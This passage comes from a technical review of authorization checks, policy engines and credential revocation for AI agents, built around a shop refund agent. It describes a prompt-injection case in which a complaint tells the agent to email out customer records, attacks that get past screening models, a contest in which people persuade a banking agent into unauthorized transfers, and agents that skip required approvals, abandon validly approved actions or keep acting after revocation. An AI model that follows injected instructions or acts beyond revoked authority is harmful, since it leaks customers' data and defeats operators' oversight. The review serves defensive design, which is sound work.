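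An MCP tool call does not arrive in this format, so Tulshibagwale and Olivier's profile adds a mapping to each tool's description. The mapping shows which parts of the tool call and the access token fill which fields. At least one field must come from the token, which the model does not write. This protects against the model naming the wrong user in the tool call. One call can need more than one permission. To copy a file, for example, the agent needs permission to read the original and write to the destination, so the mapping turns the call into two questions, one for each permission.

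In this February 2026 draft, the mapping applied only to tools whose developers had declared it. In July, *Getting Cozy with COAZ* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) announced newer drafts that give every kind of MCP message a default mapping, so a tool without its own mapping can still go through the check. The OpenID Foundation's *AuthZEN Working Group* page lists the basic format as a final standard since January 2026 and the MCP mapping as a draft.

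AuthZEN standardises the request and the response, but leaves the policy and the stored facts to the decision point. Many decision points keep no records, so the enforcement point has to send them all the information they need, including the fact that the manager has ended the permission.

### The Open Agent Passport, step by step

The Open Agent Passport also specifies how to reach the decision. Each agent has a passport, a signed record of its status, its capabilities (the kinds of action it may take) and its limits. Each separate policy pack holds the rules for one kind of action. For example, the refund pack requires every request to include an amount, a currency and a reason code.

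The passport also has an assurance level, which records how thoroughly somebody has verified the identity of the agent's owner. At the lowest level, L0, the owner only states who they are. L2 requires a verified GitHub account, L3 requires a verified web domain, and higher levels require a government-issued ID or financial records. A high level makes it easier to hold somebody responsible, but it isn't evidence that the agent will act sensibly.

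Suppose the shop's agent has an active passport at level L2 that allows refunds in US dollars of up to $100 each, for a list of accepted reasons. The agent requests $80 for a damaged lamp, and later $500 for a damaged sofa:

| Step | $80 refund | $500 refund |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Status: is the passport active? | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Capability: does the passport include refunds? | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Policy: is there a policy pack for refunds? | Yes | Yes |
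| 4. Assurance: does the passport have at least the level the pack requires, L2? | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Rules: does any reason to refuse apply? | No | Yes, the amount is over $100 |
| 6. Approval: does the passport require a person's approval? | No | Not reached |
| Decision | Allow | Deny |

A "no" at any of the first four steps ends the check with a refusal. This includes the third step, so the system refuses the request if nobody has written a policy. At the fifth step, the program refuses the request if the amount is over the limit, the currency is unsupported or the reason code is not accepted. These rules can only compare values and look them up in lists, so the check always finishes, and the same request with the same passport and policy always gets the same answer.

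The refusal comes with a code for the limit, a short explanation that the agent can pass on to the customer, and a digital signature, which matters for later audits.

The approval step comes last, so a person would see only the actions that the rules already allow. The manager would never see the $500 sofa, although that is probably the case a shop would most want a person to decide. The approval setting also belongs to the passport, so as written it applies to every action that reaches the sixth step. Uchibeke notes that the reference software does not implement this step yet. *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft extension to AuthZEN, instead lets the decision point mark a refusal as open to appeal. The action remains forbidden while someone considers the appeal, and after an approval the decision point evaluates the request again.

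The refund pack in Uchibeke's paper also does not require an order number, so a request for $80 on an order that does not exist could pass all six steps, as could a second refund for the same lamp. The rules cannot look up the order, because they may use only the request and the passport's limits. The shop would have to extend the pack and have its own software add the refund history to each request, rather than the model, which might copy a customer's false claim.

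If somebody suspends the passport after the manager's decision at 10:30, the next request fails at the first step. The sample passport also contains a daily cap, but the check handles each call separately and keeps no running total.

### Policies that depend on what happened before

Suppose the shop's agent can read customer records and send emails to suppliers. A complaint contains a hidden instruction to send those records to an outside address, and the agent obeys. A rule that checks only the email may allow it. Surapani and colleagues argue that the decision to allow an action has to consider both what authority the agent has and whether the text that led to the action is entitled to use it.

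PCAS, the system that Palumbo and colleagues built, handles the second by keeping a graph of the agent's messages, tool calls and results. Each event has links to the earlier events it depended on. The policy is a set of rules in Datalog, a logic language in which rules derive new facts from known ones. A simplified policy for the shop could look like this, with `:-` meaning "if":

```
Untrusted(x) :- Complaint(x).
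Untrusted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Untrusted(y).

Private(x)   :- CustomerRecord(x).
Private(x)   :- DependsOn(x, y), Private(y).

Denied(a)    :- OutsideEmail(a), Untrusted(a), Private(a).
```

The second line can apply to its own results, so if a note depends on a complaint, a summary on the note and an email on the summary, all three count as untrusted. The last line blocks any email to an outsider that depends on both a complaint and a customer record. PCAS allows an action only if at least one rule permits it and no rule denies it. The "compiler" in the paper's title inserts the checks from a policy like this one into an existing agent's software.

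The rules cannot determine which part of a conversation influenced the model. Once the shop's agent has read a complaint, the graph treats everything the agent writes later in that conversation as dependent on the complaint, even if the model ignored it. The policy above could therefore block legitimate emails to suppliers as well as leaks. Decisions also need an up-to-date graph, so FORGE, a later version of the system, delays each decision until the graph contains everything that led to the action.

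Palumbo and colleagues report that PCAS raised policy compliance from 48% to 93%. They used six tasks from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service conversations, and chose tasks likely to make agents break the rules. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each attempted every task five times with the policy in their instructions. They then did the same without those instructions, while PCAS enforced the policy. The table adds up the three models' results:

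| Task | Policy in the instructions | Policy enforced by PCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Book a flight without adding unwanted baggage | 10 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Refuse to cancel a flight booked by mistake | 1 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Refuse to cancel a flight because of a social event | 1 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Change an order, using the original payment method | 12 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Change several orders with different payment methods | 13 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
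| Handle a return and an exchange | 6 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| All tasks | 43 of 90 | 84 of 90 |

These numbers measure how often the agent passed the whole task, not how often it complied with the policy. None of the six failures under PCAS involved a forbidden action. In one kind of failure, GPT-5.2 left a passenger out of a booking. Some failures without PCAS were also ordinary mistakes, so the agents broke the policy less often than the 48% figure suggests.

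More than two-thirds of the improvement came from the two cancellation tasks. In one, the customer first admitted to booking by mistake, which the airline did not accept as a reason, and then said their plans had changed. The agents usually gave in. PCAS searched the whole conversation for the original reason and refused. But code has to extract that reason from ordinary language before the logic can use it, and the published rules name the same excuses that these customers gave. The test therefore doesn't show how well PCAS would handle an excuse that nobody had anticipated.

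GPT-5.2 passed two of five flight-booking trials with PCAS and four of five without it. According to the paper, the failures under PCAS were just as common without it, but this is true of the return task and not of flight booking. Five trials are too few to tell whether enforcement caused the difference. GPT-5.2 may have done worse because agents under PCAS no longer had the airline's policy, which is about 2,000 words long.

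### Screening by a second model

An organisation can also have a second model judge whether each proposed action looks harmful. Nobody then has to write a formal rule for every case, and the model can judge text that fixed rules cannot. The Open Agent Passport, for example, evaluates actions but ignores their content, so it would allow an insulting email to a permitted customer. A screening model might catch that email.

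The drawback is that an attacker who fools the first model can try to fool the second. In a study cited by Palumbo and colleagues, attackers who adapted to each of twelve published defences got past all of them, most of them more than 90% of the time. Developers can make a screening model's answers repeatable by always taking its most likely output, but Uchibeke points out that an attacker can still look for wording that changes the answer. Errors add up even without an attacker. GuardAgent, another system that Palumbo and colleagues discuss, was 98% accurate on a test of access to medical records, so it got about one decision in fifty wrong.

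Fixed rules have better reported results than GuardAgent, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Progent, a system whose rules limit which tools an agent may use and with what arguments, cut the success rate of attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark from 41% to 2%, according to Palumbo and colleagues.

Uchibeke illustrates the difference between fixed rules and a screening model with an agent that tries to make a $500 payment when its limit is $100. In this example, fixed rules block the payment, while a screening model does not flag it because it looks normal. The paper did not test this, and a screening model given the limit might well flag the payment. The better argument for fixed rules here is that comparing 500 with 100 takes no judgment, so there is no reason to risk a model getting it wrong.

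The two methods can work together. A model could label a complaint as likely fraud, and a fixed rule could then block refunds on complaints with that label. The rule would treat every labelled complaint the same way, but it would repeat every mistake in the labels.

### The passport's public test

Uchibeke's company, APort Technologies, runs a public contest called Vault, in which people try to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorized transfers. The agent uses a language model for the conversation and the Open Agent Passport to authorize transfers. By March 2026, the contest had recorded 1,151 sessions and 4,437 authorization decisions. It has five tiers with increasingly strict policies, and Uchibeke compares the first with the last:

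| | Tier 1, permissive policy | Tier 5, strictest policy |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Successful attempts | 588 (74.6%) | 0 |
| Decisions by the passport check | 586 | 1,911 |
| Share of those decisions that were refusals | 1% | 100% |

The paper presents this as evidence that firm enforcement cut the success rate from 74.6% to zero, but the passport check ran in both tiers. In Tier 1 it allowed transfers to any recipient and set high limits, and it refused only five requests. Nearly all the failed attempts failed because the model declined to request a transfer, which happened 202 times. The 74.6% therefore measures how often people could persuade this model when the policy allowed almost everything.

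The Tier 5 result follows from the tier's policy, which Uchibeke describes as granting "zero capabilities" and a $0 limit. An agent with no capabilities fails the second step of the check every time, so no transfer can go through, however persuasive the attacker. A bank could get the same result by disconnecting the agent from its payment system. The result also doesn't show whether the agent can do useful work, because an honest customer's transfer would fail in the same way.

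But elsewhere the paper states that the Tier 5 policy permits transfers within set limits to a list of approved recipients. The record of refusals fits this second description better. If the agent had no capabilities, every properly formed request in Tier 5 would have been refused for that reason. Tier 5 had 1,911 refusals, of which 150 were for malformed requests, leaving 1,761. The paper counts only 1,453 refusals for missing capabilities across all five tiers, so at least 308 of the Tier 5 refusals must have had some other cause, such as a forbidden recipient. The policy may also have changed during the contest, but the paper does not discuss this.

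If the second description is right, the result is more interesting, because the agent could make some transfers and attackers still could not get an unauthorized one. Uchibeke reports that in several sessions people convinced the model that a transfer was legitimate and urgent, but the check blocked it because the amount was too high or the recipient was not on the list. This is direct evidence for keeping the decision outside the model, although Uchibeke does not say how many sessions there were.

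The participants also chose which tier to attempt, so the two groups may have differed in skill and persistence. Uchibeke acknowledges this, and adds that most participants relied on persuasion and did not attack the software. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the passport software and runs the contest, so has a commercial interest in the result. Uchibeke promises to release the data later.

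A more informative contest would give the agent a realistic policy in every session, such as allowing only transfers of up to $100 to approved recipients, and turn on the check in a random half of the sessions. It would also include customers with legitimate requests, so that a policy that blocks every request could not score well.

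## What do the checks cost in time and lost work?

Every check holds up the refund until an answer arrives. Uchibeke timed the Open Agent Passport over 1,000 requests in each of several configurations. The cloud version took 53 ms (thousandths of a second) at the median, so half the requests took less time and half took more. The time divides roughly as follows:

| Part of the check | What happens | Time |
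|---|---|---|
| Network travel | The request crosses the internet and the answer comes back | Not counted |
| Request handling | The server decrypts and reads the request, and prepares the reply | About 8 ms |
| State lookup | The server fetches the agent's passport | 20 ms |
| Policy evaluation | The server applies the rules | 15 ms |
| Signing | The server signs its decision | 10 ms |
| Logging | The server saves the audit record after it has replied | About 9 ms, outside the 53 ms |

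The 53 ms includes only time on the server, so the shop would wait longer. If a message takes 20 ms each way, the wait is about 93 ms.

The local version avoids the network but took 174 ms, which Uchibeke attributes to running the check as a separate Python process. *CATP* (2026), an authorization and audit tool for the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, had the same problem. Starting its program with no policy to apply took just over 140 ms. Loading and applying a policy, then saving the action and the decision to disk, added about 85 ms, so the tool could process only about four calls a second.

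A policy engine that is already running can respond much faster. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured FORGE, the successor to PCAS, with 32 agents working at once. The median response time was 0.19 ms measured at the server and 0.72 ms measured in the agents' software. In a replay of recorded requests, the engine made about 24,000 decisions a second.

### Why the published figures differ so much

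Some of the fastest figures leave out slow parts of the check, such as saving a record. *AgentWall* (2026), a safety layer for agents on a user's own computer, averaged 0.198 ms for the policy evaluation alone. *KYA* (2026), a system that scores how far to trust an agent, took 1.2 ms to save one record in SQLite, a small database that runs inside a program, and 7.3 ms in PostgreSQL, a larger database server. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) timed an audit write at about 0.05 ms in a test version that kept everything in memory. The same step took 6.34 ms in the working product, which used a database.

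*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway whose decisions took 0.006 to 0.030 ms, including two encrypted database writes. Given the other measurements, the gateway probably did not wait for those writes to reach the disk, so a crash could lose the latest records. The paper compares this with a 53 ms cloud lookup, but much of the difference comes from where each check runs and what it does.

*Authenticated Workflows* (2026) reports that creating a cryptographic signature takes about 0.1 ms on an ordinary eight-core machine. Most of the passport's 10 ms for signing therefore probably comes from the cloud service rather than the cryptography.

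CommitGate, the system in Santos-Grueiro's paper, checks authority as the effect happens. Admission, its first step, took 0.17 to 0.63 ms longer than with another authorizer that received the same evidence and applied the same policy. That difference is not the time added to an unchecked action. On a desktop computer, admission took about 5 ms with either authorizer. The complete path, which also obtained a single-use permit from a separate approval service and used up the permit together with the write, took 47 to 57 ms, including web requests and disk writes.

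CommitGate should therefore add less than a millisecond to a service that already checks authorization. It would add more to a service with no authorization, but how much is unknown because the experiment did not time an unchecked write. CommitGate's 47 to 57 ms is close to the passport's 53 ms only by coincidence. The passport's figure covers a decision, measured at the server, while CommitGate's covers the decision, the permit and the write, measured at the client.

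*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) describes a much slower design. It checks an action at several stages, saves each stage to disk and tracks the action until its outcome is certain. A successful action took a median of 6.85 seconds with these protections and 2.92 seconds without them. Most of the extra time came from repeating the checks and waiting for the disk. If the reply from the outside service went missing, finding out what had happened took 10 seconds on average. Tong and colleagues call their system an unoptimized prototype, so better engineering should make it faster.

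### A task with 200 tool calls

Surapani and colleagues expect agents to make dozens to hundreds of tool calls in a session, and a detailed check to take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Suppose the shop's agent makes 200 calls, and for each one the model takes 2 seconds to choose an action and the tool takes half a second to run. These round numbers are reasonable, since *aiAuthZ* describes a typical model call as taking seconds, and Uchibeke gives a range of 200 ms to several seconds for tools.

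If the agent makes one call at a time, the task takes 500 seconds without checks. If the model instead requests ten calls at once, and the tools run side by side, the agent needs only 20 rounds and finishes in 50 seconds. The added delay then depends on whether the decision point can also work on ten checks at once:

| Time per check | One call at a time (500 s) | Ten at once, checks side by side (50 s) | Ten at once, checks in a queue (50 s) |
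|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 0.2 s (0.04%) | 0.02 s (0.04%) | 0.2 s (0.4%) |
| 50 ms | 10 s (2%) | 1 s (2%) | 10 s (20%) |
| 200 ms | 40 s (8%) | 4 s (8%) | 40 s (80%) |

Even a slow check adds little to the total time when an agent makes one call at a time, because the model takes much longer than the check. In FORGE's customer service tests, checks raised the average time for an airline task from 67.1 to 70.7 seconds. The average for a retail task fell slightly, from 63.8 to 63.6 seconds, presumably by chance.

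A slow check matters much more when no model call comes between the actions. Suppose the agent writes a script that reads 200 order records at 20 ms each. The script takes 4 seconds without checks and 44 seconds with a 200 ms check before each read.

Queues can also form inside a fast system. *ARACDE* (2026) added permission checks to the MySQL database using Cedar, a policy language. The check took only about 0.06 ms per query, but the overhead grew from 4.0% with one thread of work to 15.6% with sixteen, as the threads competed for the authorization system. (The overhead stayed below 3.9% in the test that the paper treats as its main measure of throughput.)

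Such a queue can leave the median time almost unchanged. In AID-Guard's database, the median write time stayed near 0.58 ms as the number of writers rose from one to eight, but the 99th percentile, the time that only one write in a hundred exceeds, rose from 0.7 to 105 ms. An agent that sends ten calls together and waits for all of them has about a one in ten chance of at least one delay that long.

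Asking a second model to judge each action takes more time. *Authenticated Workflows* reports that such a check takes 150 to 500 ms, which adds 30 to 100 seconds to 200 calls made in sequence. *ToolFence* (2026) reduces this delay by using fixed rules to approve calls that match the task's plan and asking a model only about the rest. On 200 test tasks, the average time was 10.3 seconds with ToolFence, 6.31 seconds with no defence, and 81.7 seconds with CaMeL, a defence that has the model write a restricted program for each task.

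### The price of an up-to-date answer

A system can save time by caching, or keeping a copy of earlier information for reuse, but the copy may be out of date. Google had to deal with this problem in the system that stores permissions for services such as Drive, Calendar and YouTube, described in *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019). The system held more than two trillion permission lists and answered millions of checks a second, at least 95% of them in less than 10 ms. It keeps copies of its data in tens of data centres around the world, so most checks can use a nearby copy, and it caches results that many requests need.

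Checking an outdated copy of the permissions can cause what Pang and colleagues call the "new enemy" problem. Suppose Alice removes Bob's access to a document, then asks Charlie to add new material. If a check uses a copy of the permissions from before the removal, Bob can read Charlie's new material. Zanzibar could avoid this by always looking up the latest permissions, but it would then have to coordinate distant data centres for every check, which would be slow and could fail if a connection broke.

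Zanzibar instead uses a token called a zookie, which contains a time. When Charlie saves the new material, the document service gets a zookie from Zanzibar and stores it with the new version. When Bob later tries to open that version, the service sends the zookie with its request, and Zanzibar must use permissions at least as recent as the time in the zookie. Alice removed Bob before that time, so Zanzibar denies him access. Any copy of the permissions that is recent enough will do, so most checks can still use a nearby one.

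The zookie protects the new material, but Bob may still be able to open the old version for a while, because its zookie dates from before his removal. When someone tries to edit a document, Zanzibar ignores zookies and checks the latest permissions. A refund is more like an edit than a view, so Zanzibar's speed when it uses nearby copies is a poor guide to how fast the shop's checks would be.

SpiceDB, a similar system made by AuthZed, lets developers choose how fresh each answer must be. AuthZed warns in its documentation that a "fully consistent" check bypasses the cache and greatly increases the delay. Even then, the answer doesn't include changes written after the check starts.

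Surapani and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit a system that reuses a decision without checking its context. A safe cache has to discard a decision when the agent's authority, the tool's definition or the surrounding facts change. Each refund changes the refund history, so the shop shouldn't reuse the decision on one refund to approve another.

### When no answer comes

If the decision point is offline or too busy to reply, the Open Agent Passport blocks actions by default ("fails closed"), so the shop's agent could not pay refunds until the service recovered. Operators can set it to allow actions instead ("fail open") during development or while they move to the new system, and the audit log records that they did so. AID-Guard also fails closed if it loses its stored record of permissions.

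Pang and colleagues designed Zanzibar for high availability because Google's services would have to deny users access if it didn't respond. Over three years it was available more than 99.999% of the time, so it was down for less than about five minutes a year on average.

An agent that makes many calls needs this reliability more than one that makes a few. If the decision point randomly fails to respond to one check in 1,000, a task with 200 checks has an 18% chance of at least one failure. At one failure in 100,000, the chance falls to 0.2%. Real failures come in clusters, so they would interrupt fewer tasks but affect more calls in each. The agent can often wait and try again, but an outage mid-task may leave the work half done. For example, the shop's agent might cancel a customer's order for a broken lamp and then be unable to place the replacement order.

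Failing open lets the refunds continue, but it also gives an attacker a way to bypass the check. Surapani and colleagues describe an attacker who gets an agent to make many borderline requests that are each slow to evaluate. Enough of these requests could let a forbidden action through unchecked if the system fails open. The same attack stops legitimate work if the system fails closed.

It is less clear how agents recover from such outages. Santos-Grueiro did not test failures of the services that issue approvals, so the speed and safety results for CommitGate do not show how much work would be lost in an outage.

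### When a refusal costs more than the check

After a refusal, the agent has to work out what to do next, which can take much longer than the check. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* tested this on agents that look for links between medicines and health problems. An agent needed approval from a supervising program before reading drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration. Without enforcement, the agents usually skipped this step. FORGE blocked 40 attempts over 15 runs, and the agents then obtained approval and tried again. They still gave the right answer in every run, but the average time per run rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds. The increase works out to about 3 seconds per refusal, thousands of times longer than a FORGE check.

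These refusals were correct, because the agents had broken the rule. A policy can also block the work that the user wanted. The same paper tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. All three versions below repeated the user's request to the agent as it worked, which is a simple defence in itself:

| Policy | Legitimate tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
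|---|---|---|
| No added policy | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Check that the user asked for the effect and that its target comes from an acceptable source | 62.5% | 0.9% |
| Refuse important actions once the agent has read untrusted text | 33.2% | 0.6% |

The strictest policy stopped few attacks that the middle one missed, but it reduced the share of legitimate work completed by a further 29 percentage points. These results give a shop little reason to choose it.

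Exact-effect binding can lose just as much work when an agent could reasonably do a task in more than one way. Tong and colleagues gave agents single-use approvals that listed the exact arguments in AgentDojo's model answers. DeepSeek V4 Flash then completed 20 of 48 ordinary tasks, down from 41, and Qwen3 Max completed 25, down from 42. In most of the failures that appeared only with this protection, the agent called an approved function with different arguments.

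In a second experiment, Tong and colleagues approved kinds of values instead of exact ones and allowed three uses of each approval. DeepSeek then completed 22 tasks, compared with 12 under exact approvals, and Qwen completed 26, compared with 17. None of the 864 attack runs across the approval types caused an unsafe effect. But DeepSeek had completed 20 tasks under exact approvals in the first experiment, so differences of this size may partly be chance.

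Some wrongful refusals come from simple errors in the rules. In one of AgentWall's tests, the agent tried to delete a temporary folder. AgentWall was supposed to ask the user, but it refused outright.

Letting the model decide whether to go ahead can also lose work. In one of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, models had to commit or abandon an action after seeing whether its approval was still valid, with no chance to check again. GPT-5.6 Sol abandoned all 54 actions whose approval was still valid, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 abandoned 32 of them.

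### Checks that react to irrelevant changes

Many services give each record a version number that goes up whenever anything in the record changes. An approval can include the version number the approver saw, so that it becomes invalid if the record changes. Suppose the manager approves a refund on version 7 of an order. If a colleague then adds a delivery note, the order moves to version 8 and the service rejects the refund, even though the note is unrelated.

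Santos-Grueiro found refusals of this kind when agents updated support tickets. Changes to a field that the agent had not read caused four refusals for Qwen2.5-7B and three for each of the other four models. Each model also sent two approved changes to the same ticket together. The first change raised the version number, so the service refused the second. Two models then read the ticket again and completed the second change with a new approval. A third sent the change again and got a new approval. Sonnet stopped, and Qwen repeated its mistake and did not finish.

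The check can be even broader if it relies on one counter for a whole service. In another test, Santos-Grueiro made nine harmless changes, such as editing an unrelated record. The protected services refused the agent's action in all nine cases when they used service-wide counters, but allowed it in all nine when they checked only the facts that mattered to the action. Both versions refused the action in all six cases where the change had removed its authority, so the broader check lost work without making the system safer.

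More attempts fail when many agents work on the same record. In CommitGate's contention test, sixteen workers tried to change one target at the same moment, each with a permit for its current version. The first write raised the version number, invalidating the other fifteen permits, so only 6.25% of the attempts succeeded. With four workers, 25% succeeded. When each of the sixteen workers had a separate target and a permit that lasted 10 seconds, all the attempts succeeded. The simpler authorizer also completed 6.25% on a shared target, so the loss comes from the version rule and not from CommitGate itself.

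When sixteen workers try to change the same order at once, a check may accept only one change. Refusing the other fifteen is right if the changes conflict, as sixteen refunds for one lamp would, but it wastes work if they are harmless notes. If every refused worker retries immediately and only one succeeds each time, the group needs 136 attempts to make all sixteen changes. The last worker waits about half a minute if each retry also needs a 2-second model call.

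Permits that last longer cannot solve this, because they still name the old version. But permits that expire too soon also cause losses. When all sixteen workers ran inside one client program on the desktop, a typical permit waited 342 ms before the worker used it. When permits expired after 100 ms, almost every attempt failed, even when the workers had separate targets. Santos-Grueiro then gave each worker its own program on cloud machines, which cut the wait to about 21 ms. With the same 100 ms limit, 95.5% of attempts succeeded with both services on one machine and 96.75% with them on separate machines. With a 300 ms limit, at least 99.69% succeeded in every repetition.

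## How much can an agent still do after its permission is withdrawn?

At 10:30 the manager withdraws the refund agent's permission, with twenty complaints still in the queue. The agent may still hold a token that the payment service accepts, and it may have started work that will finish even if the agent does nothing more. The maximum damage from the token is simple to calculate, but work already under way is harder to stop.

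### Three limits on a credential the agent still holds

If a service checks only the token itself, an agent can keep using a revoked token until it expires. The exposure is greatest when somebody revokes the token just after the authorization server issues it. An agent that carries out v actions a minute with a token that lasts T minutes can then carry out up to v × T unauthorized actions. The shop's agent pays two refunds every three minutes, so a one-hour token allows up to forty unauthorized refunds. The manager revokes the token halfway through the hour, which leaves the agent time to pay all twenty refunds still in the queue.

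The authorization server can instead notify the payment service as soon as the manager withdraws permission. The service accepts the token until the notice arrives, so the limit is v multiplied by the network delay. With a two-second delay, the shop would lose at most the one refund under way, but an agent that made 100 calls a second could still make 200 calls.

A credential can also expire after n actions, and the agent then has to request another. If the agent has used it k times when the manager revokes the permission, it can still take n − k unauthorized actions before it needs a new credential, which the authorization server will refuse to issue. The agent can therefore take at most n unauthorized actions, however fast it works.

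Parakhin, an engineer at the identity company Okta, sets out all three limits in *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) and argues that expiry times suit people better than agents. If a revocation takes 60 seconds to work, a person making one request a second can make 60 more, while software making 10,000 a second can make 600,000.

With n = 1, the agent needs a new credential for every action. If the authorization server looks up the current permission each time, it is in effect checking before each action. The agent can still take one unauthorized action, because the manager may revoke the permission after the server issues the credential and before the agent uses it. A smaller n also requires more requests. A task with 200 actions needs 4 credentials at n = 50, 20 at n = 10 and 200 at n = 1. If each request takes 50 ms, the requests add 0.2, 1 or 10 seconds.

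In Parakhin's simulation, each agent counts its own actions. A hijacked agent could ignore its count, so in a real system the service that carries out the actions should do the counting. If three services accept the same credential and count separately, an agent limited to n actions can take 3n.

A limit on the number of actions also sets no deadline. With a credential for fifty refunds, the shop's agent could pay all twenty outstanding ones, even the next day. A credential can carry both an expiry time and a count, and stop working when it reaches either limit. Neither limit accounts for how much harm an action does, and Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker could use the n actions for whatever does the most damage.

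### Parakhin's simulation

Parakhin tested these limits in a simulation that runs in ticks, units of time with no fixed length. In the main scenario, an agent that synchronises sales records carries out 100 actions per tick, and the authority revokes its credential at tick 0. An expiring token lasts 60 ticks, a pushed notice takes 5 ticks to arrive, and a counted credential allows 50 actions. The table gives the average number of unauthorized actions over ten runs, for this scenario and two others:

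| How access ends | Limit | Sales agent | Chain of payment agents | Agents with a sudden burst of activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The token expires | Speed × time-to-live | 6,000 | 29.9 | 2,950.8 |
| The authority pushes a notice | Speed × network delay | 500 | 14.9 | 108.0 |
| "Check-on-use" | Speed × (network delay + time between checks) | 2,400 | 35.3 | 10.8 |
| The credential runs out after n actions | n for each credential | 50 | 32.3 | 16.0 |

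Under the strategy that Parakhin calls check-on-use, the simulated sales agent checks its permission only every 23 ticks and relies on the last answer in between. With one tick added for the network, it acts on an outdated answer for 24 ticks, which at 100 actions per tick makes 2,400 actions. The scenario states a network delay of 5 ticks, which would give 2,800 actions by the paper's own formula. A fresh lookup before each action should have stopped the agent almost at once, because only an action already checked but not yet completed when permission was withdrawn could still have gone through.

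Parakhin's results come from a simulation, not from measurements of a deployed system. The sales agent's speed never changes, so all ten runs give the same result, and the simulation in effect multiplies its inputs. Its main result, that counted credentials allow 120 times fewer unauthorized actions than expiring tokens, follows from the choice of 50 actions and 60 ticks.

Counted credentials had a less clear advantage in the other scenarios. The payment agents worked slowly and their tokens had only 20 ticks left, so a credential limited to 60 actions did slightly worse than simple expiry. In the burst scenario, the token was valid for 3,000 ticks but the simulation ran for only 300, so the token could not expire. Check-on-use did best there because the next scheduled check came about two ticks after the revocation, while the pushed notice took ten.

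Parakhin cites the Replit deletion as an example of damage during a revocation delay. But nobody had revoked that agent's credential, so a shorter delay would not have saved the database.

All three limits start from the moment of revocation, which can happen only after a person or system notices the problem. Surapani and colleagues list events that should end an agent's access, including a leaked credential, an unusual pattern of calls, a change of model and the end of the task. Some of these are easy to detect automatically. The shop's software can detect when the queue is empty, so it could revoke the token then without waiting for the manager.

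### How real systems withdraw a token

OAuth has a standard way for a client to ask the authorization server to cancel a token. The server then has to make sure that other services are informed. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) point out in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* that, according to the standard, some servers may be informed of a revocation later than others, with a delay that depends on how services communicate with the authorization server. If the shop's payment service checks tokens itself, it may not detect the revocation before 11:00.

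Introspection avoids this problem. The payment service sends each token it receives to the authorization server, which reports whether the token is still active. After the manager revokes the token, the next refund fails. According to *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), this adds a network trip to every request, but the delay is acceptable in most cases. The payment service also depends on the authorization server being available. If the payment service saves time by storing each answer for a minute, a revocation can take up to a minute to work.

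Short-lived tokens partly replace revocation. With the five-minute tokens that the same proposal suggests, the shop's agent could still pay three or four refunds after the manager withdraws its permission, but nobody would need to notify the payment service. However, if the authorization server is down, an agent cannot keep working after its current token expires. The delay before an agent loses access can also grow when agents pass tokens down a chain, because an agent at the bottom may depend on renewals at several levels above it.

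A short credential lifetime helps only if the service keeps checking that the credential is valid. *Delegation and Revocation, the Missing Links in the Web's Chain of Trust* (2019) describes a related problem with short-lived website certificates. A browser can resume an earlier secure session without the full certificate check, which may let the session outlast the certificate that established it. Similarly, an agent could keep acting after its token expired if the service checked the token only when opening a long connection.

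The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), an OpenID Foundation specification, defines notices for events such as the end of a session. An identity provider signs each notice and either pushes it to other services or lets them check for it at intervals (polling). Pushing avoids the wait between polls, but under CAEP each service decides what to do with the notice, so the total delay depends on the installation.

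Microsoft's continuous access evaluation uses this approach for services such as its online email and file storage. When an administrator disables an account, Microsoft's identity system notifies these services, which reject the account's existing tokens. Microsoft aims for this to happen almost immediately but has documented delays of up to 15 minutes, long enough for ten refunds at the shop's rate.

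Because these services no longer have to wait for a token to expire, Microsoft can let tokens last longer. Its ordinary access tokens last 60 to 90 minutes by default, while tokens under continuous access evaluation can last up to 28 hours. Longer-lasting tokens need fewer renewals, but a service that misses a notice may have to wait much longer for the token to expire.

### When a notice arrives but the agent continues

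Liu and colleagues tested what happens when a revocation notice is lost in the last step of delivery. They used 16 cloud machines and Keycloak, an open-source identity server that can send CAEP notices. Keycloak sent each notice to two receivers, and each receiver passed it to four gateways, which allowed or blocked tool calls. They then blocked the connection between one receiver and its four gateways. The receiver still accepted and stored the notice, so Keycloak recorded a successful delivery.

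After each revocation, the team sent 225 calls that would write a file or a database row. When all the connections worked, the gateways refused every call. With one receiver cut off, all 112 calls assigned to its gateways took effect. This happened in all 30 rounds, and again in 30 more on a second set of machines. Just under half the calls took effect because the cut-off receiver served four of the eight gateways, so that share doesn't indicate how often such failures happen in practice.

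The team also tested a live agent running GPT-4.1-mini on ten file and database tasks, each run twice under each condition. They revoked access after the agent's first call. When the gateways enforced the revocation, the agent made 31 more calls, all refused. When the revocation notice did not reach the gateways, the agent made 344 calls after the revocation, which caused 145 changes. The agent completed very few of the tasks, so the test is weak evidence of how a competent agent would use the extra time.

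Polling alone would not have fixed this failure, because once a receiver acknowledges a pushed notice, Keycloak treats it as delivered and no longer offers it for collection. Liu and colleagues would count a revocation as complete only when every known gateway has confirmed that it now refuses the agent, and separate records show no protected effect during a set period afterwards. They suggest pausing high-impact calls until the gateways confirm, or sending those calls through a direct check.

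This rules out a false report of success, at least for the gateways and period it covers. However, a disconnected gateway still cannot receive the revocation. It can fail closed, refusing actions when it has not received a recent message from the authority, but this also stops legitimate work when the connection is lost.

### Stop controls in agent frameworks

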